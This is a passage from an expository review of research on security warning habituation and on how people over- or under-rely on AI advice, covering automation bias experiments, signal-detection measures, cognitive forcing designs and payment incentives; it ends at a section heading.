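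People may pay less attention to a repeated warning without becoming less cautious. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) explain in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* that the brain responds more weakly to repeated images of many kinds. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* cites a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 over three viewings. Someone who has already read a message may need only two seconds to recognise and obey it.

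Better evidence comes from a field experiment in which Vance and colleagues measured what people did. Over three weeks, participants downloaded Android apps, some of which triggered warnings about the permissions they requested. People heeded the standard warnings much less as the weeks went by. When the warnings changed in appearance, the decline was slower and most of the effect remained at the end. According to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), small changes in appearance led people to heed warnings "20 percent more of the time".

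This is good evidence that habituation changes behaviour and that a simple redesign can slow it. But the study tested app permission warnings rather than phishing warnings, and it lasted only three weeks. Over years of office email, even four versions of a warning would become familiar. People can also heed a warning without judging well. If a warning is often wrong, a design that keeps people obeying it for longer prolongs the harm.

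Forcing people to interact with a warning may also slow habituation. Pham and colleagues cite experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which features that did this kept working despite repetition. Those results would favour disabling the link in the email, so that people have to click the real address inside the warning. None of the workplace trials tested such a design over time.

### A tag on every outside email

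Many organisations mark all email from outside with the word "external". The tag needs no phishing detector, so it appears on every outside email, including genuine messages from suppliers, patients and customers. In the hospital trial, a tag in the subject line or the sender field had no significant effect. A modest effect is still possible, particularly in the sender field, where, by a rough calculation, the result only just missed significance.

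The tag worked much better as a banner in the body of the email, where it cut login attempts by 53 percent. The hospital's plain-text phishing warning was also a banner, so comparing the two is a fairly direct test of a general notice against a specific one. About 46 of the 587 people who saw the general notice tried to log in, compared with about 19 of those who saw the specific warning. That difference is much too large to be due to chance, but the wording of the two banners also differed in other ways.

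The choice of email also favoured the tag. A message from the hospital's own cafeteria shouldn't come from outside, so the "external" tag was a clue that it was fake. The tag wouldn't help people spot a fake invoice from a supplier, because the supplier's genuine invoices carry it too.

The gap is likely to widen over time. Staff see the tag many times a day, which dulls their attention, and nearly always on harmless mail, which gives them a good reason to ignore it. A warning that depends on a detector can stay rare and usually correct. Pham and colleagues describe its proper role as covering the few cases that software can't settle. But if the detector flags a large share of genuine mail, its warnings will become as familiar as the tag, and staff will probably learn to ignore them too.

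## How is biased reliance on AI advice measured?

Researchers studying AI advice, like those studying phishing links, have to count two kinds of mistake: following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice. But when a person gives the same wrong answer as an AI system, the AI may have misled them, or they may have already believed that answer. To tell which, researchers need to know what the person would have answered without the advice.

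### Answer, advice, final answer

In the standard design, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. For example, a radiologist might call a scan healthy, see that the AI has marked a tumour, and decide whether to change the diagnosis. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used this design or a longer version of it.

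The informative cases are the disagreements:

| Person's own answer | AI's advice | If the person switches | If the person doesn't switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of correct ones that they reject. Reliance is fully appropriate when both rates are zero. Some researchers calculate these rates over all recommendations, which is simple but counts people as overrelying on the AI even when they had already made the same mistake themselves. Others follow Schemmer and colleagues and include only cases where the person's initial answer differed from the AI's. They report how often people whose initial answer was wrong switched to correct advice (relative AI reliance)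 and how often people whose initial answer was correct rejected wrong advice (relative self-reliance). Someone who relied on the AI perfectly would score 1 on both measures.

In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 experiments reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. The phishing experiments that counted only clicks on bad links have the same gap, since they did not measure how often people avoided legitimate links.

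However, researchers have proposed asking people to answer first as a way to reduce overreliance, so an experiment that does this may find less overreliance than occurs in ordinary use, where the AI's answer often comes first.

Reliance is a behaviour, so a trust questionnaire, which measures an attitude, doesn't capture it directly, though it would be easier to run. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them, or distrust it and have to use it anyway. In one experiment with doctors, radiologists rated advice labelled as coming from an AI as lower in quality but still relied on it. Even an accurate trust score is a single number for the whole system, so it can't show whether people followed the right recommendations and rejected the wrong ones.

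### Evidence that the biases occur

Some of the largest effects come from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the benefit of right ones.

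A simulation with radiology residents found a much smaller gap. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents chose the right next step for 84 percent of breast-imaging cases when the AI's estimate was correct and for 67 percent when it was wrong.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. Most found some automation bias, and professional experience was the most consistent protection against it. Three found none, including one in which people deciding whether to end teachers' contracts were more likely to act on a low AI score if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch-sounding one. They followed the AI when it agreed with a stereotype, which looks more like confirmation bias. Romeo and Conti searched for studies using terms such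 as "automation bias" and "over-reliance", so they may have missed experiments in which people used AI advice without much trouble.

#### Pathologists under time pressure

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, looked for automation bias and anchoring in 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had only ten seconds per image for half the images in each round. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

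In 38 of the 560 judgements made with the AI (7 percent), an expert who had been right without the AI was wrong after receiving wrong advice from it. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong without the AI was right after receiving correct advice. By this count, the AI did slightly more harm than good, although it brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average.

The 7 percent is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right, so the overreliance rate was higher. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert might estimate 24 percent one day and 26 percent two weeks later, crossing the threshold without any advice. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

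Time pressure didn't make these cases more common (there were 19 with it and 19 without), but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 points with it and 19 without. To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues used a regression that predicts each expert's final estimate from their own first estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55. Under time pressure, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

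These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. An expert who ignored the AI would still give a final estimate close to the AI's whenever both were close to the truth, and this alone would give the AI a positive weight. Time pressure also makes a person's first estimate less reliable, which could shift weight to the AI's estimate even if nobody paid it more attention. A second measure, based on how far experts moved their estimates, also rose under time pressure (from 0.48 to 0.54), but it ignores direction. An expert who moves from 20 percent to 10 percent when the AI's estimate is 40 percent scores 0.25, despite having moved away from the advice.

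Experiments that vary whether people see the AI's assessment before or after forming their own give better evidence of anchoring. Romeo and Conti describe one by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the AI's assessment first were more likely to agree with its mistakes.

#### A biased AI and a rare disease

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. Suppose 1 percent of women screened for breast cancer have it, and the test detects 80 percent of cancers but flags 10 percent of healthy women. Only about 7 percent of the women who test positive have cancer, though many people, including doctors, guess far higher.

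von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, tested whether a biased AI makes this worse. They had 46 people in Britain diagnose 120 invented patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, after reading that dengue is very rare in Europe. The participants answered alone, saw the AI's diagnosis and answered again. For half of the patients, the advice came from a model trained on equal numbers of each disease. For the other half, it came from a model trained mostly on dengue cases, which diagnosed dengue too often. Both models were right about exactly half of the patients shown.

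Advice from the balanced model lowered the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the dengue-heavy model raised them by more than half. As people kept using the dengue-heavy model, they also chose dengue more often before seeing its advice, so its bias had evidently spread to their own judgement.

The reliance rates are harder to interpret. When people began with a wrong diagnosis and received correct advice, they switched to it 55 percent of the time with the balanced model and 12 percent with the dengue-heavy model. They resisted wrong advice 58 percent of the time with the balanced model and 75 percent with the dengue-heavy one. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the excess of dengue diagnoses and began to disregard the model's advice. But some may have rejected these diagnoses because dengue is rare, which is the correct use of the base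 rate. The researchers had generated equal numbers of patients with each disease, so a person who reasoned this way would count as underrelying whenever the patient did have dengue.

They also conclude that people didn't neglect the base rate of dengue before receiving any advice, because people chose dengue less often than a cold. But people still chose dengue for roughly a quarter of the patients, according to the regression, even though the instructions had mentioned only six locally acquired cases in Europe.

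#### How common is overreliance?

People also differ in how well they use AI advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave a target-identification task to 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's. Kahn and colleagues think military training and experience with AI may explain this, but they can't prove it. They also warn that rejecting good advice can do as much harm as following bad advice, citing the crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

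The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, concludes that people show automation bias in some contexts and that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. It highlights an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. In effect, the suggestion was a default that took effort to change, so the interface nudged people towards overreliance. The report also notes that there is little long-term evidence and that researchers have limited access to data on how people use AI systems in practice.

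### How less overreliance can mean more errors

Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Its users accept 95 percent of the right ones and 75 percent of the wrong ones. After the designers add a nudge, such as a notice asking people to check each recommendation, users accept 85 percent of the right ones and 50 percent of the wrong ones. Assume that users who reject right advice always make an error, and that users who reject wrong advice find the correct answer half the time.

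| | Before the nudge | After the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 15 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected and answered correctly | 2.5 | 5 |
| Correct answers out of 100 | 78.5 | 73 |

The nudge reduced the overreliance rate from 75 to 50 percent, but it also reduced accuracy by 5.5 points. People rejected eight more right recommendations and lost a correct answer each time. They also rejected five more wrong recommendations, but this added only two and a half correct answers.

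Accuracy would still fall, from 81 to 78 percent, even if people always found the correct answer rather than finding it only half the time. The result depends much more on how often the AI is right. Under the original assumptions, the same change in behaviour would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 56 percent of the time. Many experiments, including the one by von Felten and colleagues, use advice that is wrong half the time to get enough errors to study. A nudge that raises accuracy in such an experiment could lower it with a better AI.

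### Discrimination and the threshold for acceptance

The acceptance rates mix together how well a user tells right recommendations from wrong ones and how convincing a recommendation must be for the user to accept it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. In this theory, each recommendation strikes the user as more or less convincing. Right recommendations tend to be more convincing than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap and can be drawn as two overlapping bell curves. Discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the curves. The user accepts every recommendation above some threshold, and can raise or lower that threshold without getting any better at telling right from wrong.

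The formula for discrimination is:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Fifty percent is the middle, so its z is 0, while 75 percent gives 0.67, 85 percent gives 1.04 and 95 percent gives 1.64. So d′ was 1.64 − 0.67 = 0.97 before the nudge and 1.04 − 0 = 1.04 after it.

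The nudge therefore barely changed people's discrimination between right and wrong advice. It mainly raised their threshold for accepting advice, so they rejected more of both kinds. If only the threshold had changed, the drop in acceptance of right advice to 85 percent would have come with a drop in acceptance of wrong advice to about 53 percent. The actual figure for wrong advice was 50 percent.

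A nudge that improved discrimination might have halved acceptance of wrong advice, from 75 to 37.5 percent, while leaving acceptance of right advice at 95 percent. That would have doubled d′ to 1.96 and raised accuracy to about 82 percent.

The simple gap between the two acceptance rates gives a different impression, because it grew from 20 to 35 points. But a stricter threshold can widen the gap by itself, because it lowers a rate near 100% by less than it lowers a more moderate one. The phishing tasks in which Lain and colleagues had people identify a link's domain did improve discrimination as measured by the formula, raising d′ from 0.66 to 1.30. The formula assumes that both curves are equally wide. If they aren't, a shift in the threshold can look like a change in discrimination, so small differences in d′ are weak evidence of one.

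In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied this method to ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI's answer differed from their own, people adopted it 34 percent of the time if it was right and about 20 percent if it was wrong. These averages imply a d′ of about 0.4, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad. They also imply a high threshold for accepting advice, since people mostly kept their own answer.

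In those disagreements, the AI was right about 62 percent of the time, while people's final answers were right only about 52 percent. They would have done better by always switching to the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues propose instead that a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer settle each disagreement. When they simulated this with the recorded answers, it was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the advice, but it required a second opinion in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

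How well people discriminate between good and bad advice also depends on whether they find out who was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust a consistently right chatbot 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent. Without this feedback, the right one persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the wrong one 48 percent. Much everyday advice comes without feedback, or with feedback that arrives too late to help.

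### When accepting almost everything is reasonable

In the invented example, a user who accepted all 100 recommendations would get 80 right, more than either before or after the nudge, but would have an overreliance rate of 100 percent. With a d′ of about 1, even the ideal threshold would add only a fraction of a point. It can therefore be rational for someone to follow a system that is usually right if they can't tell when it is wrong, and a high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show bias.

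Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found the same pattern with real users. They told 192 people that a chatbot was right most of the time but not always, and had them question it about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The chatbot's direct answers were right 75 percent of the time. People scored 55 percent alone and 71 percent after talking to it. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the chatbot was wrong, but their overall score implies that they answered incorrectly in about 100 of the 576 cases where it was right. Their scepticism was partly justified, since they moved less towards its wrong answers than its right ones, but it lost them more correct answers than it gained them.

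Evidence of bias is stronger when people ignore clear signs of an error, or follow an AI more readily than an equally accurate person. Jones and colleagues tested the second possibility and found that people trusted AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent of the time. Some of that difference may be due to better arguments from the AI advisers, because the AI and human advisers wrote their own messages.

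Accuracy isn't always the right goal either. In the invented example, the nudge would be worthwhile if accepting wrong advice were more than about twice as harmful as any other error. And if an organisation employs someone to catch an AI's mistakes, a person who accepts all the AI's advice may score very well on accuracy while catching none of them.

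## Does making people think first reduce overreliance on AI?

Designers have tried to reduce overreliance through cognitive forcing, which adds a step that makes people think before they see or accept an AI's advice. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), staff in those fields use checklists, take "diagnostic time-outs" or have to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

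With AI advice, the step takes four main forms. People may have to give their own answer first, which should stop the AI's answer from acting as an anchor. They may have to wait for the advice, in the hope that they form a view in the meantime. The interface may hide the advice until people ask for it, which makes deciding alone the default and adds the friction of a click. Or it may give only part of an explanation, so that people have to work out the rest. These are all nudges, because people can still accept the advice.

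### An early experiment with meals

In *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment that much later work builds on, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers photos of meals. For each meal, the workers had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from about ten options. A simulated AI made a suggestion for each meal. For a quarter of the meals, it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrates, an error that workers might notice if they looked closely at the photo.

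Some people worked without the AI. Others immediately saw its suggestion, with an explanation of how many carbohydrates each replacement would save and how well the flavours matched. The three forcing designs used the same suggestion and explanation, but people had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

| Picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with forcing |
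|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right (calculated from the other two rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing people to think first reduced the share of wrong AI suggestions they followed from 64 to 48 percent (p = .003). When the AI was wrong, they chose correctly more than three times as often as people who saw the advice immediately. But people with no AI did far better than either group, so forcing undid a little less than half of the harm from wrong advice.

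Forcing also seems to have made people follow right advice about 5 percentage points less often. A difference that small could be chance, but it would explain why overall accuracy barely changed. People's ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d′, rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. If the figures are accurate, that is an improvement, although 0.5 is still poor. With these figures, forcing would reduce overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 80 percent of the time.

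The benefit was less clear for the complete decision, which also required choosing the best replacement. People followed the AI's wrong suggestions in full 26 percent of the time with forcing and 30 percent without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The three forcing designs also didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether answering first, waiting for the advice or asking for it works best.

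Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The average ratings only modestly support this. On a five-point scale, people rated the system as more complex with forcing (2.95 compared with 2.64), but they found the task no harder. They trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it often, but neither difference was significant. They were least keen to use the design with no AI. The claim of a trade-off rests largely on correlations: people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. That could happen even if nobody minded the forcing, since people who trust an AI are more likely to follow its mistakes.

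The experiment also measured need for cognition, a trait reflecting how much someone enjoys demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2 to 11 percent among people high in this trait, but only from 3 to 6 percent among people low in it. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing could therefore widen an existing advantage. But a rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that the difference between the two gains could be chance. Both groups also got much better at picking the ingredient to remove, by 21 and 17 points respectively.

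### More time to move away from the AI's answer

In the meal experiment, people who had to wait did so before seeing the advice. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, instead put the AI's answer on the screen from the start and varied how long people had to reconsider it. They describe the decision with a formula:

odds of choosing the AI's answer = (evidence)^α × (AI's advice)^β × (prior belief)^γ

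Each term in brackets is a ratio showing how strongly that factor favours the AI's answer over the alternative. For an unbiased person, all three exponents equal 1. Under anchoring, β is greater than 1, and under confirmation bias, γ is greater than 1. Suppose the AI is right four times out of five, the person had no prior view, and their own evidence favours the other answer by 5 to 1. The odds for the AI's answer are then 1/5 × 4 = 0.8, so the person should reject it. If β is 2, the odds become 1/5 × 4² = 3.2, and the person follows the AI.

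One theory of anchoring is that people start from the suggestion and move away from it gradually, stopping when the effort no longer seems worthwhile. If so, more time should reduce the bias. To test this, Rastogi and colleagues had 47 people predict whether students would pass a course, using predictions from an AI they were told was 85 percent accurate. People had between 10 and 25 seconds per student and couldn't move on early. For eight of the 36 students, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. People rejected 48 percent of these when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25.

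For the other 28 students, people disagreed with the AI about 10 percent of the time, however long they had. Extra time seems to have helped them reject bad advice without making them generally more suspicious. However, the researchers had chosen the eight reversed cases as ones that people should be able to get right. The AI was also wrong about roughly a quarter of the other students, and because people disagreed with it so rarely, they can't have rejected more than about 40 percent of those wrong predictions.

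In a second experiment with 479 people, however, extra time did almost nothing to undo the effect of seeing a wrong answer from the AI. One group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. When the AI was both unsure and wrong, this group was right 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 36.4 percent for people who always had about 18 seconds. People who had 25 seconds and no AI were right 61.8 percent of the time.

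Another group had the same time limits and also saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low. They were right in 43.8 percent of these cases, a significant improvement, but the confidence label may have caused it. Overall accuracy was between 61 and 62 percent in every group, including the one without AI. When the AI's confidence was high, the group with the same time limits but no label had only 10 seconds, yet they also agreed with the AI less often (84 percent, compared with 88 percent in the groups with constant or random limits). Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these people came to distrust the AI because they spent most of their time on its weakest predictions.

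More time can also increase reliance. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on decision support in emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice. They were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they had more time. This fits the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues if time helps people move away from their starting answer, whether it was the AI's or their own. The 2025 paper also cites evidence that showing the advice first may give a better balance of speed and accuracy under time pressure. Having people answer first may therefore suit a radiologist who isn't rushed better than a team treating a trauma patient.

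### Part of an explanation or all of it

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations on two tasks. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution with either no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

People were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and least likely with full explanations. These results fit better with the simpler idea that explanations help by making suggestions easier to check than with the idea that they help by leaving a gap for people to fill, in which case partial explanations should have worked best. Someone who can see the length of every step on a suggested route, for example, can add them up and compare the total with another route.

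*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) develops this account by treating overreliance as the result of weighing effort against benefits, and cognitive forcing as a way of changing the effort required. In the paper's five studies with 731 people, as summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. This may be why explanations did so little in the meal experiment. The explanations gave details about the replacements, but to catch an error people had to notice that the AI had overlooked something on the plate.

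Partial explanations reportedly reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. That result doesn't measure how often people rejected correct ones, which partial explanations could plausibly increase. Someone who sees only half the reasoning behind a correct suggestion may be unable to confirm it, whereas a full explanation could help reduce both kinds of error.

### When forcing made no difference

*AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients posed a risk of violence. None of three forcing designs reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, and this was clearest among people low in need for cognition. The study of partial explanations found that people high in this trait benefited more from explanations. Both findings make the concern about unequal benefits more credible than the meal experiment alone does.

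One possible reason for the failure is that thinking longer helps only if people can find the error. They can see in a photo of a meal the ingredient that the AI missed, but they can't check in a patient's file whether he will become violent. In the student experiments, extra time also helped most clearly with predictions that the researchers had picked because people knew enough to reject them.

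Forcing has also had mixed results in writing tasks. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, studied 34 people who edited a language model's answers to questions for a company's human resources department. Each person completed eight tasks and could check the answers, some of which contained invented information, against a source document. The three forcing designs, called Highlighting, Formulate and Read First, improved the average quality of the final answers but didn't significantly reduce the damage from the invented information.

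People often wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to it, even when the two contradicted each other. They can keep both answers when writing, whereas a diagnosis requires them to choose one, so having an independent answer makes a disagreement with the AI hard to overlook. With only 34 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but experiments with multiple-choice answers could not have detected this problem at all.

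Asking people about the content of an answer may be more useful than just slowing them down. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which questions that prompted people to reason about a chatbot's answer helped them tell flawed claims from sound ones.

### Making the advice easier or harder to reach

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which began as the British government's nudge unit, ran a much larger test of access to advice. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes the experiment, in which 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States answered questions known to trigger common biases. One group had no AI. A second could choose to consult a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A third had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering. A fourth had to do the same, but their chatbot had instructions to encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

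BIT describes the third group as seeing advice by default. Since people couldn't answer without sending a message, it was closer to a compulsory consultation. It had large effects on three of the biases:

| Bias | What BIT measured | No chatbot | Had to consult the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | How many more people kept a hotel booking, despite a better free room, after paying a large fee instead of a small one | 29 points | 16 points |
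| Outcome bias | How many more people switched to a less reliable taxi route after one unlucky journey | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | How far a high random number raised the median estimate of daily births in the US, compared with a low one | 24,000 | 2,000 |

Neither the optional chatbot nor the reflective one significantly reduced the effect of sunk costs, and both were significantly worse than the compulsory, direct chatbot at reducing outcome bias. The reflective chatbot's only success was in making people's answers to two moral dilemmas about a runaway train more consistent, and this happened only when people saw the dilemmas in a particular order.

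These results mostly show that good advice improves answers if people see it. For the births question, the chatbot could supply the correct figure of roughly 10,000 a day, which leaves little room for anchoring. BIT didn't systematically vary whether the advice was right, so the experiment didn't test overreliance.

One question gave some evidence of what happens when the advice is poor. People chose between magazine subscriptions, and half of them also saw a decoy, an obviously inferior option meant to make an expensive subscription look like a bargain. The decoy had no effect on people without AI, but it swayed people who had to consult the chatbot. In BIT's own tests, the chatbot sometimes identified the decoy and still recommended the expensive subscription. Making advice hard to avoid thus seems to have spread the chatbot's mistakes as well as its good answers. An on-demand default would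 limit the harm from bad advice, but people would also miss good advice.

The comparison between groups has a serious weakness, because people dropped out at different rates. Of those who started, 94 percent finished without a chatbot, 83 percent with the optional one, 70 percent with the compulsory one and 65 percent with the reflective one. Montgomery and colleagues describe this problem, in which the treatment affects who remains in the analysis. The people who finished were fairly similar across the groups on the characteristics BIT recorded, but they may have differed in patience. The drop-out also matters in practice, since an employee who finds a compulsory step tedious may look for a way around it.

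Finally, BIT removed the chatbot and gave everyone new questions about decoys and sunk costs. The groups no longer differed significantly, so neither the direct advice nor the prompts to reflect had worked as a boost.

### When the extra step is on disagreement

Friction can also make people more likely to accept the AI's answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,784 people, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlights. Participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Some only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one, so disagreeing with the AI was more work for them.

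People who had to enter corrections left more errors uncorrected, which the abstract presents as a harm of the extra step, but they also changed fewer figures that were already right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68 percent compared with 66, p = .028), but about the same as the other group's in a regression that adjusted for people's characteristics. The extra step therefore seems to have made people less willing to disagree, with no clear effect on accuracy.

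Four of the seven figures used to score people were wrong. Requiring a correction would probably look better with an AI that was usually right, but it might still be a bad idea where a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary change.

The type of error mattered far more than the requirement. People caught 82 percent of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions. People who took longer caught more errors, but they also changed more correct figures. They chose how long to spend, so this doesn't show what extra time would do for everyone else.

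### Paying people to decide for themselves

Beck and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus for being among the most accurate 10 percent, but it made no meaningful difference. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) paid people for independent decisions instead. Such a payment is an incentive rather than a nudge, but it helps show how much of people's reliance on AI comes from trying to save effort.

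Their model starts with a person who earns γ for a right answer, loses β for a wrong one, and spends effort worth λ if they solve the problem alone. P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right. Accepting the AI's answer brings an average of P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β. Solving the problem brings the same with P_H in place of P_AI, minus λ. So accepting is the better choice whenever

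P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

If a right answer pays 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and the effort of answering alone feels like losing a penny, it is rational for an employee to accept advice from an AI that is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than they are. Their employer would still see this as overreliance. A bonus of λ / P_H for each right answer reached alone would correct the problem, because the employee would collect it with probability P_H and so recover λ, the monetary value of the effort, on average.

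Holstein and colleagues tested two bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photos. For each photo, people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or classify the photo themselves. The total they could earn was the same in all three groups.

| | Ordinary pay | Bonus on every photo | Bonus only when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
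| Accepted the AI's answer without solving | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Accepted it where the AI was better than people | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Accepted it where people were better than the AI | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photos completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced acceptance of the AI's advice, but the drop was much larger on photos where the AI outperformed people than on photos where it did worse.

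Some of that fall in reliance was only apparent, because people could remember the AI's answer, choose to solve the problem themselves, and enter the same answer to collect the bonus. With a bonus on every photo, 45 percent of responses followed this pattern, compared with 17 percent under ordinary pay. Some will have been honest agreement, since a careful person often reaches the same answer as the AI, but several participants said they had copied the AI for the bonus. Such copying would also explain why accuracy rose on photos where the AI was better, even though people seemed to be relying on it less.

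Holstein and colleagues conclude that the targeted bonus improved accuracy and the general one harmed it. Both differences are about one percentage point, and the statistics behind them look wrong. With 60 people per group, the targeted bonus's effect size of d = 0.09 would normally give a t-value of about 0.5, far below the roughly 2 needed for significance, but they report 5.04. Their method of weighting participants probably treated the data as if they came from many more people. The reduction in acceptance is large enough to remain significant after correcting for this, but the changes in accuracy are not.

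The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photos completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person in five minutes, compared with 16.3 under ordinary pay and 17.0 with the bonus on every photo. An employer who wanted the most correct answers would therefore have preferred the bonus on every photo, which the paper warns against.

### Professionals, coding agents and repeated use

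Programmers who review code written by AI agents face a similar trade-off between speed and care. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a compulsory explanation box may improve the average result in an experiment but teach experienced reviewers to fill it with meaningless text. It adds that introducing this step without extending the deadline could leave less time to think about the most important changes. These are arguments, not experimental results, but the people who collected bonuses by copying the AI's answer behaved similarly.

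Answer-first designs are also harder to apply to longer conversations, because they are meant for a single question with advice that appears at one moment. When someone spends an hour working with a chatbot, its suggestions influence which questions they ask next, and it isn't obvious when they should give an independent answer. *AI Watchdog* found no earlier test of whether cognitive forcing protects against manipulation in conversations with several turns.

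Zelun Tony Zhang's doctoral thesis reports that people were especially likely to over-rely on an AI when decisions were difficult and after they had used it repeatedly. But *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested cognitive forcing in single sessions. Someone who has to give an answer before seeing the AI's may take the first ten cases seriously and then enter a quick guess for the next thousand, and they will have good reason to if the AI is usually right.

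## Does telling people that the AI may be wrong help?

Making people think before every answer takes time. Many AI products use a much quicker method and tell people that the AI can be wrong. These warnings differ in how specific they are. A line under the chat window is the same for every answer, an error rate describes one system, and a highlighted word marks a particular claim. A more specific warning is more likely to help people decide which answers to reject, provided it points to the real errors.

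### The line under every answer

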